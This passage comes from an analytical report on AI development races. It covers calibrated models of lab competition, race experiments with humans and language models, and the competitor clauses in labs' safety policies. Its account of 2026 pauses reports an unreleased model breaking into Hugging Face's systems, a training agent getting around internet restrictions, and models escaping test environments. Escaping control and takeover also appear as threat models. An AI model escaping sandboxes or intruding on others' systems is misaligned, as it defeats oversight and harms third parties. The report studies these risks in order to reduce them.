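The hazard externality is there because the rivals also benefit when one lab lowers the risk, and the lab ignores their benefit.

If a common rule slows all the labs together, the hazard falls by the full $V$ and no lab's chance of winning the prize changes. The only loss is from discounting. Labs that coordinate to maximise their joint payoff therefore accept a month's delay whenever $V$ is at least $r$, or 0.25 per cent, while the threshold for racing labs is 33 times as high.

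A single domestic lab would face the same low hurdle. With $N = 1$, both terms that contain $N-1$ are zero. The lab has no rival to win the prize from and no other lab whose losses it could ignore. It may still move too fast for society, like the monopolist in Choi and colleagues' model.

### From one lab to five

The table shows how the number of labs affects the race. The row for one lab uses Gan's results for coordination because the hurdle is the same in both cases.

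| Labs | Hurdle (% a month) | Research share | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

As in the toy contest, the first rival adds the most risk. Merging two labs into one lowers the probability of catastrophe by 47 percentage points and merging three into two lowers it by 22, but merging five into four makes no difference. With four or more labs, each already uses all of its compute for capability research except the 5 per cent set aside for safety, leaving none to serve customers, which no real lab could sustain for long.

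A research share of 0.06 per cent is close to a pause. A lab with that share would need its compute to double almost ten times, which takes nearly five years, before it had as much for capability research as a racing lab has at the start. A single lab in this model therefore spends most of the 69 months waiting while safety knowledge builds up, and then goes through something like an ordinary takeoff. It also keeps buying chips at the racing pace throughout, because compute in the model grows at the same rate whatever the labs do. A real lab that had nearly stopped improving its models might struggle to raise the money for those chips.

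### Inputs that nobody measured

Several of the main inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for slowing domestic AI development. They include the number of companies (three), the 18-month takeoff period and the 75 per cent probability of catastrophe at full speed. The AI Futures Project offered these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of controlling AI.

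Gan also imposes the research share of 50 per cent and then calculates the value of $\kappa$ that makes three labs choose it, so we can't use the model to determine whether three labs would race that fast. The model also attributes to the contest any speed that discounting and the hazard externality can't explain, although real labs may hurry for other reasons, such as overconfidence.

Spending figures make some of these inputs look reasonable, but no comparable figures exist for the probability of catastrophe. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers, so research took around 60 per cent of the two combined. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic, which is equivalent to doubling every six months, and threefold a year at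 OpenAI.

Gan therefore repeats the calculation with a probability of 25 per cent at full speed, the chance the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. Three racing labs now run a 25 per cent risk and coordinated labs 3.8 per cent, so the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. By the same equations, two racing labs would run a risk of about 15 per cent and four or five about 30 per cent. Risk still rises with the number of labs, but merging three into two now lowers it by about 10 percentage points instead of 22.

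The main cause of the racing also changes with the level of danger. At 75 per cent, removing the contest while keeping the hazard externality would cut the risk to 12 per cent, and removing the externality while keeping the contest would cut it to 33 per cent. Each effect strengthens the other, because a lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much relative weight to everything it gains from speed. At 25 per cent, the externality explains more of the gap than the contest on average. Merging the labs into one removes both effects, but a measure aimed only at the commercial prize would achieve less if the danger is low.

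When the full-speed risk is below about 12 per cent, discounting and the hazard externality alone push three labs past a research share of 50 per cent, and the calibration fails. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger are 5 to 10 per cent, though the surveys didn't ask about a full-speed takeoff. A single lab would still choose a research share below 50 per cent at those levels. At a risk of 10 per cent and a research share of 50 per cent, a month of delay is worth 0.63 per cent, which is more than the single lab's hurdle but less than the 0.75 per cent that three labs require without any contest.

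The length of the takeoff also affects how hard the labs race. With a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, no value of $\kappa$ makes three labs settle on a research share of 50 per cent. The same total danger falls within fewer months, so each extra month of exposure does more harm and delay is worth less. If $\kappa$ stays at 0.075, three labs race at the 95 per cent limit when takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months, and choose 33 per cent when it lasts 36 months. The probability of catastrophe is between 66 and 79 per cent in all these cases, compared with less than 10 per cent when the labs coordinate. Changing the speed of takeoff therefore affects the gap between competing and coordinated labs much less than changing the assumed danger.

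### When each lab brings its own hazard

In the main table, the industry's total hazard at a given research share is the same with two labs as with five. Adding a lab makes each lab responsible for a smaller part of that total, which gives each another reason to hurry. Keeping the total fixed is suitable if the danger depends mostly on how fast the whole industry moves. But if any lab's AI could escape control on its own, each additional lab is another source of danger.

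Gan also considers this case. Each lab carries a third of $H$ however many labs there are, and the hurdle becomes

$$V = 3r + 3\kappa\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)\pi.$$

Discounting and the hazard externality now contribute 0.75 per cent a month whatever the number of labs. The contest part is largest with three labs. With more than three, each lab's chance of winning is so small that it gains less from finishing a month earlier. The table shows the results of these equations.

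| Labs | Hurdle (% a month) | Research share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.33% | 4% |
| 2 | 7.5 | 34% | 56% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 8.0 | 44% | 83% |
| 5 | 7.5 | 34% | 87% |

With five labs, each is as cautious as it would be with two, but the total risk is much higher because there are five sources of hazard. Gan hasn't proved that this holds outside the calibrated cases. Someone who looked only at how hard each lab was racing could wrongly conclude that adding the fourth and fifth labs had made the industry safer.

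If each lab is a separate source of danger, merging five labs into three lowers the probability of catastrophe by 12 percentage points, compared with 6 in the main table. Mergers among many labs therefore reduce the risk more under this assumption, even though the remaining labs race harder. Merging three labs into two lowers the probability by about 20 points under either assumption.

### Whose chips the merged lab uses

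In Gan's model, each lab keeps its own compute when others enter or leave, so going from three labs to two in the tables removes one lab and its chips. In a real merger, the new company would keep the chips of both labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms, however many there are.

In these equations, pooling the chips makes no difference as long as labs race below the limit. A lab with twice the compute can keep the same pace with half the research share, and it has the same reasons as before to choose that pace. But when labs are at the limit, their supply of chips holds them back. If five labs had to share the compute of three, the takeoff period would last about 17 months instead of 14.6, and the risk would be about 76 per cent instead of 81. Merging them into three labs would lower the risk by only a point or so, because the merger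 would give each lab a weaker reason to race but also more chips.

Pooling also raises the top speed. One lab with the chips of three, and a research share of 50 per cent, would get through the takeoff period in 12.5 months with a risk of about 85 per cent. The merged lab in the model has no reason to go that fast. A real one might if investors or the government wanted it to hurry, and the country would then run a higher risk than with three labs racing.

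### How much a merger could achieve

The 6 per cent risk for a single lab depends on its owners being very patient, because the calibration uses a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, far below the returns that technology investors usually hope for. Since a lone lab's hurdle is its discount rate, Gan's other results show what less patient owners would choose. If they discounted the future at 0.75 per cent a month, or 9 per cent a year, the takeoff period would last 55 months and the risk would be 12 per cent. At 2.75 per cent a month, or 33 per cent a year, takeoff would last about three years and the risk would be 33 per cent. That is still well below the 53 per cent for two racing labs, but it shows that the risk from a merged lab depends heavily on who owns it.

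A single lab also needs years in which it is free to wait. Gan calculates that coordinated labs able to delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months would choose a research share of 7.7 per cent and finish in 30 months, with a 47 per cent risk. Two competing labs finish less than three months sooner, with a 53 per cent risk. With this deadline, merging three labs into two achieves most of the risk reduction possible from a full merger, and merging the last two lowers the risk by only 6 more points. The deadline represents pressure from abroad, and a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), adds rivals to the model explicitly.

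Waiting helps only if researchers learn something useful in the meantime. Gan (2026) writes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that "nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard". The calibration derives this productivity from another of the AI Futures Project's illustrative numbers, a 40 per cent risk under strict regulation. If labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add months of exposure, and a single lab would have no more reason to slow down than three. If safety research were a quarter less productive than assumed, three labs would race at the limit with an 89 per cent risk, while coordinated labs would face a 7 per cent risk. A merger therefore helps most when safety research is slow but does make progress.

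The labs in this model also choose one research share and keep it for the entire takeoff period, so they cannot show the mutual restraint that Fudenberg and Koh find when the danger is high. If the danger is as high as 75 per cent, two labs might slow down more than in the table, and a merger would then achieve less. A fixed share also prevents a lab from saving its slowdown for the last few months, when its models are strongest. The AI Futures Project thinks extra time is worth most then, partly because smarter AI can help with the safety work.

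Timing could also limit the benefit. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that in 2027 AI will become good enough to replace a company's human researchers, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By then the takeoff period would already have begun, so a merger that took a year or two to negotiate and carry out might come too late to affect much of it.

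Making a head start less decisive would lower the hurdle, as having fewer labs does. If a head start mattered half as much for winning the prize, three separate labs would cut their research share to 8 per cent and take 29.4 months, with a 49 per cent risk. That is slightly better than merging three labs into two. Making it easy for customers to switch between labs' models would have this kind of effect, because the first lab to arrive would find it harder to keep them.

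## Evidence that rivalry makes AI firms cut corners

The models above assume that developers respond to rivals as a calculating firm would. Experiments can test whether people respond this way, and the labs' policies and decisions give some idea of how real firms behave. The evidence so far suggests that developers respond to their rivals' safety choices, but it doesn't show how much difference one more or one fewer domestic lab makes.

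Many experts believe that competition is dangerous. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. "Competitive dynamics" tied for the highest average severity. The experts estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that it would cause a catastrophe (for instance, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) within five years if nobody took additional precautions, and a chance of no more than 10 per cent with practical precautions. But the survey's definition covers competition by "AI developers or state-like actors", so the results can't be used to separate the risk of a race between American firms from that of a race with China.

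### People in a two-company race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online to race in pairs, and 340 finished. Each participant ran a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round, without knowing what the other would choose. Safe moved the company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points immediately: 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe opponent, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

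The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, and companies that tied for the lead split them. A winner then risked losing everything it had earned. This risk equalled the share of rounds in which it had played Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

In a nine-round race with a cap of 60 per cent, two companies that always play Safe tie and earn 59 points each. A company that plays Unsafe once against a Safe opponent wins the whole prize with a risk of less than 7 per cent, and can expect about 103 points. But if both always play Unsafe, they tie again and can expect only about 27 points each.

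Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play Safe more often with a cap of 90 per cent than with one of 60 per cent, and that people's attitudes to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. People behaved almost identically under the two caps, perhaps because a single Unsafe round against a Safe opponent is still worth about 99 points at the higher cap. People did play Unsafe more often with a cap of 10 per cent, a condition the experimenters added later.

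Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the data for other patterns. This is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, since enough comparisons will produce some patterns by chance. The clearest pattern was that people copied their opponents. Among participants who had just played Safe in a roughly level race, the odds of playing Unsafe next were 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. In a second analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the ratio fell to about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

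The effect of falling behind is less certain than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both companies played Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter, so people who were behind took more risks. This result is barely significant in one version of the analysis ($p = 0.048$) and not significant in another ($p = 0.11$). After a round in which both played Unsafe, the same estimates imply that the leader was slightly more likely than the follower to play Unsafe again.

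Every participant had exactly one rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful with no rival or less careful with two. Earlier contest experiments, which Fernández Domingos and Han review, provide some indirect evidence that the number of rivals matters. People in those experiments often took greater risks when their chance of winning was low, and each additional rival lowers that chance.

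The experiment also leaves out the risk that unsafe choices impose on others, because a winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose only their own points. In Gan's model, labs race partly because their rivals bear much of the added risk. Participants might have been more careful or more reckless if they could also have harmed others.

### Language models with up to five companies

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put language models in charge of the companies. In two-company races, the seven models they tested differed widely in how often they played Unsafe. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17 per cent of the time and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the human participants.

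Two small OpenAI models also played 180 races with three, four or five companies, in which each model competed against copies of itself. The table shows how often they played Unsafe, averaged over the three risk caps. The two-company figures come from a separate set of races.

| Model | Two companies | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 14% | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 55% | 84% | 87% | 84% |

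Neither model played Unsafe steadily more often as the number of companies grew. GPT-5.4-nano played it far more often with three companies than with two, which would fit the idea that rivals make a developer less careful. But Pham and colleagues didn't run matched two-company races, so other differences between the two sets of races may explain the increase.

Adding companies also reduced each one's share of the benefit, which is fixed in each round. If all of them play Safe, each earns 1 point a round with two companies, earns nothing with four, and loses 0.2 points with five. The instructions to the models also became longer as companies were added. For these reasons, Pham and colleagues don't attribute the differences to the number of companies.

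The effect of being behind also varied with the model and its instructions. When the instructions didn't describe the company's executive, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. When they described an executive who liked risk, the order reversed, with 63 per cent when leading and 50 per cent when last. GPT-5.4-nano behaved almost the same in every position.

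These comparisons are hard to interpret because a company's past choices determine its position. Unsafe development is faster, so reckless companies tend to end up in the lead, which could explain the reversal. Pham and colleagues also count companies tied for first as leaders, so when every company has played Safe, all of them are leaders. This could make leaders look more careful than they are.

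It's also unclear how well such models understand the game. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules correctly but worked out how a move would change the race only 22 per cent of the time. Changing the executive's description from very cautious to very fond of risk raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The number of companies had a much smaller effect, so these races are poor evidence about how real firms would respond to another competitor.

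In the theoretical models, the first rival adds the most risk. Neither experiment tests this, because neither includes a company without rivals.

### Safety commitments that depend on competitors

Two frontier labs have written competition into their safety policies. One is OpenAI, which announced in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if "another frontier AI developer" released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to the news report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". The clause shows that OpenAI expected competition to put pressure on its safeguards, but not that it has ever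 weakened them for this reason.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its original 2023 policy required it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces this requirement with plans that Anthropic intends to follow whatever others do, and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone. Anthropic describes a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

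Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it made the change in response to pressure it expected. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told *Time* magazine it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to *Business Insider*.

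Competition wasn't the only reason. Anthropic (2026) also wrote that tests of dangerous abilities were too ambiguous to persuade other companies and governments to act, and that some of the old policy's safeguards might be impossible for any single company. It cited a RAND report that says protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". A lab without competitors would have run into these problems too. The old promise was also weaker than it looked. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, earlier versions already allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones.

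An appendix to the new policy sets out when Anthropic would still delay its models. Anthropic promises to do so, if necessary, when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model as capable as its own. It also promises to delay for as long as it takes to match its competitors' safety, provided that every competitor with highly capable models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes no such promise when a careless competitor is close behind. The appendix remains in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

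Under this policy, the number of labs directly affects safety, because one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from its second promise. Suppose that each competitor independently has a 70 per cent chance of being careful enough. The promise is then binding 70 per cent of the time if there is one competitor, but only $0.7^3 \approx 34$ per cent of the time if there are three, because all three must be careful.

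The labs' wording doesn't show whether they worry more about domestic or foreign rivals. OpenAI refers to "another frontier AI developer" and Anthropic to "other frontier AI developers" and "competitors", terms that fit Google as well as DeepSeek. If the American labs merged and the new company adopted Anthropic's rule, a careless Chinese lab close behind could still release the company from its promise.

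Competition can also raise standards. Anthropic hoped its 2023 policy would start a "race to the top", and it reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic has an interest in presenting itself as the leader, and its rivals might have written such frameworks anyway. Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor that finds a much better safeguard, if it can do so at a similar or lower cost. Participants in the human experiment copied Safe moves as well as Unsafe ones, and labs may do the same.

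### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI slowed its work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, although it had close competitors. In July one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a different model still in development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its testing, paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development.

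OpenAI was following its own *Preparedness Framework*, which requires adequate safeguards during the development of a model at the critical level, even if the company has no plans to release it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI went further on 18 August and announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that the company put its largest planned run of this kind on hold.

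The second pause came after an AI agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, and then stopped all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It promised not to resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further.

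These decisions are evidence against the simple claim that a lab in a race never stops. But in Gan's model with three evenly matched labs, finishing two weeks later, the length of the pause announced in August, lowers a lab's expected payoff by only about 1.3 per cent. A lab could therefore race hard and still think a short pause worthwhile to fix a serious security problem. OpenAI also kept selling its existing products. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, the September pause didn't affect ChatGPT or the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models.

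OpenAI also had commercial reasons to be careful. A lab whose models break into other companies' computers may face lawsuits and new regulation, and lose business customers who worry about their own data. Choi and colleagues' model includes this kind of motive, since greater liability makes a firm wait at lower levels of risk. Such motives protect less well against a catastrophe whose harm would fall mostly on other people, or one so large that no firm could pay for the damage.

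OpenAI's competitor Anthropic also slowed some of its work. The same Chinese report describes three incidents in which Anthropic's models escaped from test environments. Anthropic responded by moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and pausing non-essential training. It did this only months after dropping its promise to pause, which suggests that a lab's written commitments do not reliably predict what it will do. Both companies may have been reacting to similar accidents, or each may have found it easier to slow down because the other was doing so. In September their chief executives also supported calls for a joint slowdown.

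### Separating the number of firms from other causes

All the American labs face roughly the same competitors at any one time, so comparing OpenAI with Anthropic in a given month can't show how an additional competitor would affect them. Comparing 2023 with 2026 doesn't help much either, because over that period the models became more dangerous, Chinese labs got better and politicians lost interest in regulation. A firm's ownership may also affect how much it cuts corners, however many rivals it has. In 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees argued in a court filing that the company's planned restructuring would encourage it to cut more corners.

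The public record is also selective. A lab can present a pause in training as responsible behaviour, but it has little reason to announce that it skipped a test to meet a release date. The documented cases may therefore make labs look more careful than they are.

A better experiment would assign people at random to races with one, two, three or more companies, while keeping the payoffs for each company as similar as possible. An accident could also hurt the other players. The researchers could tell some participants that their rival was domestic and others that it was foreign, which would help separate the pressure of domestic rivalry from that of foreign rivalry.

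To test whether rivalry makes real AI firms cut corners, researchers would need to know when each model finished training and was released, how much staff time and compute the lab spent on testing, and which planned tests it dropped. A regulator could collect these records in confidence. Researchers could then check whether labs shorten their testing after a rival's unexpected release, and whether a Chinese model such as Kimi K3 has the same effect as an American one. If two labs merged or one closed, researchers could also compare the closest competitors of the labs involved with labs that had barely competed with them. If the closest competitors then spent longer on testing and the others didn't, that would be much stronger evidence that having fewer rivals makes a lab more careful.

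## What a foreign rival changes

When another country has its own lab, a merger at home still leaves the merged company with one competitor, and in both the toy contest and Gan's model the first competitor adds the most risk. Delay also carries a new risk, because a country that slows down may lose the lead to a less careful developer.

### States treated as single actors

Most models of international races treat each state as one player that picks its own level of safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, adapt the race of Armstrong and colleagues in this way. There are two states, and each one's performance $k$ is again its capability minus its level of safety. In Armstrong's race the better performer always wins, but here luck matters too, and the first state wins with probability

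$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1}+e^{mk_2}}.$$

The parameter $m$ measures how decisive the race is. A state that outperforms its rival by 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time if $m$ is 1 and 73 per cent if $m$ is 10.

More enmity between the states never makes the race safer and usually makes it more dangerous. Greater decisiveness usually raises the risk too, because states have more reason to cut corners when a little extra performance greatly improves their odds of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues think races become more decisive as the technology gets closer. For example, physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission when estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. As that uncertainty shrank, American scientists became more secretive and pressed ahead without checking some necessary calculations.

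The effect of a close race depends on what the states know. If each can see the other's capability, states that are far apart can be careful, while states that are nearly level give up much of their safety to get ahead. If each knows only its own capability, a weak state takes large risks because it can't tell whether it is close behind or hopelessly behind. Openness is safer unless the race is very decisive. In one example with high enmity, openness becomes the more dangerous condition once $m$ passes about 6.

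Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the case where the loser's work can cause a disaster. If both states' precautions count equally and enmity is 0.9, states that know nothing about their capabilities choose a safety level up to 45 per cent lower than if only the winner's precautions counted. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution, much like the labs that ignore the hazard externality in Gan's model. A state that minds a disaster less takes more risks, and a more careful rival responds by lowering its own safety level.

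Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a close race can be safer than an uneven one. In their model, two states gain knowledge over time and decide in each period whether to deploy a technology or wait. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker one it understands better.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* predicts that the laggard will wait to deploy until it has caught up if the states are only moderately hostile or its technology is poor, so catching up makes the race more dangerous. But a very hostile laggard with a decent chance of winning will risk deploying what it already has, and the leader may rush to deploy first. In that case, catching up lowers the risk, because the laggard can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

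These results differ partly because the states in Emery-Xu's model choose only once, while those in Stafford's can wait and learn. China is a few months behind the United States and on poor terms with it, so it looks more like a laggard that can still compete than one with no hope of winning. A merger of American firms that slightly lengthened the lead might make China more reckless, while one that greatly lengthened it might persuade China to give up. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their results to manage the gap between great powers, and think reducing enmity may work better.

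Stafford and colleagues get similar results with three players. A race with one leader and two laggards is safest when enmity is fairly low, and a three-way tie is safest when enmity is high and the laggards are capable. But all three players are equally hostile to one another, so they can't represent two American labs and a Chinese one.

Treating a state as one player also hides how its industry arrives at a level of safety. That level results from the choices of several labs, each trying to beat the others, and no government sets it directly. A model with one player per state in effect assumes each country's labs have already merged, so it can't be used to study what a merger would change.

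### A follower that learns from the leader

Gan's companion paper *Agreements Have a Clock* adds a foreign follower to the calibrated model of the takeoff period. The follower starts six months behind and always works at full speed. While it is behind, its capability $F_B$ grows at

$$\dot{F}_B = \underbrace{a_B e^{\gamma t}\,\frac{\phi(F_B)}{\phi(0)}}_{\text{own research}} + \underbrace{\delta\,(F - F_B)}_{\text{diffusion}}.$$

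The follower's own research speeds up as it gains chips and better models. Diffusion is the flow of knowledge from the leader through publication, imitation, staff moves or theft. It closes a fraction $\delta$ of the gap each month (10.6 per cent in the calibration).

If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice as long as its six-month lag suggests. Diffusion shrinks along with the gap, so the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research. For a constant research speed $a$ and an initial gap $G$, the catch-up time is

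$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right).$$

The 12-month figure is the AI Futures Project's judgement. The paper works backwards from this figure and the six-month lag to infer that diffusion initially supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress. This share is sensitive to the lag. In the constant-speed version, it would be 94 per cent with a four-month lag and 58 per cent with an eight-month one.

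A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely only if it advances at least as fast as the follower's own research would at the same level of capability. In the calibration, this requires a research share of about 0.85 per cent. At the 0.06 per cent that a single lab chooses without a foreign rival, the leader would lose its lead after about 13.6 months.

The follower is also dangerous, and its safety knowledge grows only half as fast as a leader's does at full speed. The table shows the probability that either country's AI causes a catastrophe under different policies for the leader, while the follower keeps racing. The middle columns assume that the danger ends everywhere once either country completes its takeoff, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to neutralise the other's. The last column assumes that both countries continue until they complete their takeoffs.

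| What the leader does | Global risk | From the leader's AI | From the follower's AI | Global risk if both finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Caps the risk in each month | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| Research share of 0.85% | 72% | 13% | 59% | 72% |
| Research share of 2.5% | 57% | 24% | 33% | 83% |
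| Research share of 5%, safety share of 25% | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does more safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |

Two of these policies make the leader's own takeoff safer but raise global risk when the follower is racing. The monthly cap lowers the risk from the leader's takeoff from 75 to 65 per cent but raises global risk from 80 to 97 per cent. The restriction to older models lowers the first risk to 68 per cent but raises global risk to 87 per cent. Both policies slow the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff period, when its models are most dangerous. The follower can then catch up, leaving the world with two very dangerous programmes at once. Policies that spread the delay over the whole period do better, especially if they also move compute into safety research.

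*Agreements Have a Clock* doesn't model a merger, but we can infer from it how one that slows the home side might affect risk. In Gan's one-country model, replacing three racing labs with a single lab lowers the risk from 75 to 6 per cent. With a foreign follower, the best constant research share that keeps the lead lowers global risk only from 80 to 57 per cent, and more than half of the remaining risk comes from a programme that the merged lab doesn't control. The lab could lower global risk to 41 per cent by also moving compute from customers to safety.

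The timing of the slowdown could matter more than the merger. A merged lab that hurried through the early stages and became cautious only near the end might raise global risk, as the monthly cap does. Yet the AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable near the end.

If both countries carry on until they finish, going extremely slowly looks better. The 0.85 per cent share then has the lowest global risk of the policies in the table, at 72 per cent. A slow leader gives the follower less to copy and more time to build its own safety knowledge. So anyone who favours a merger because it would slow the home side needs a view on whether the winner could end the danger from the loser.

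### Firms racing inside states that race

Gan's two papers nearly cover both levels, but separately. One analyses how labs in one country race. The other, *Agreements Have a Clock*, takes the home side's pace as given. It doesn't solve for "a joint equilibrium of domestic labs and governments", and the follower in its model never responds to the leader.

Other models of AI races have the same gap. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* extends its main result to many players but doesn't group them into countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a game between two countries that could build superintelligence and leaves the games inside each country to future work. It notes that a ruling party facing an election may make short-term choices that conflict with the nation's long-term interest.

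*Compound Attrition Games* (Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman, 2026) solves the contest within a coalition and the contest between coalitions together. In its general model, members compete over shares of the spoils while their coalition fights another, and their choices determine how long the coalition can endure. But the model's winner is the side that holds out longest, whereas the side that arrives first usually wins a technology race.

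The toy contest can be extended to two levels, again only as an illustration. Suppose that three home firms and one foreign firm have equal resources, and that no firm values a rival's success, even one from its own country. This is the same as the earlier contest with four firms, so each puts $3/7$, or 43 per cent, of its effort into speed.

Now let the home firms merge into a company with $R$ times the resources of the foreign firm. If the home company puts a fraction $x_h$ of its effort into speed and the foreign firm puts in $x_f$, their expected payoffs are

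$$U_h = \frac{Rx_h}{Rx_h + x_f}(1-x_h), \qquad U_f = \frac{x_f}{Rx_h + x_f}(1-x_f).$$

Neither can do better by changing its own choice when

$$Rx_h^2 = x_f(1-2x_h) \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_f^2 = Rx_h(1-2x_f).$$

$R$ is 3 if the merged company keeps the resources of all three firms, and 1 if it ends up with no more than one of them had.

| Home side | Home effort on speed | Foreign effort on speed | Home finishes first | Disaster | Safe home win | Safe foreign win |
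|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate firms | 43% | 43% | 75% | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| Merged, resources pooled | 25% | 40% | 66% | 30% | 49% | 21% |
| Merged, resources of one firm | 33% | 33% | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The merged company puts less effort into speed because it no longer has to beat its former domestic rivals. The home side therefore finishes first less often than it did with three firms, but it is more likely to win safely. If the merger lost more than about a third of the firms' combined resources, for instance because staff left or investment was cancelled, a safe win would be less likely than before.

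The foreign firm removes most of the safety benefit of merging the home firms. Without the foreign firm, merging three home firms into one lowers the risk of disaster from 40 per cent to zero, but with it the risk falls only from 43 to 30 per cent. A model with one player per state can therefore understate the risk. If it treated the three separate home firms as a single actor with their combined resources, it would put the risk at 30 per cent instead of 43.

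The home side's lower chance of finishing first depends on the assumption that doubling a firm's speed doubles its odds of winning. If speed mattered more, so that doubling it quadrupled the odds, a merger with pooled resources would lower the home side's chance of finishing first only from 75 to 74 per cent, while the risk of disaster would fall from 60 to 41 per cent.

How much the merger reduces risk depends on how much each home firm values a safe win by another home firm. If each valued it as highly as its own, the three would already behave like the merged company, and merging them would change nothing. The reduction also depends on the merged company being free to slow down. If the government made it keep putting 43 per cent of its effort into speed, the odds of winning and the risk of disaster would be the same as before the merger.

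### How the rival might react to a merger

In the toy contest, the foreign firm eases off slightly when the home firms merge. A real foreign government might instead be alarmed by the merger and push harder. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argues that states with no common authority above them try to preserve their relative power, and that a rising state may alarm its rivals. International relations scholars describe a related problem, the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself provoke a response that leaves both worse off.

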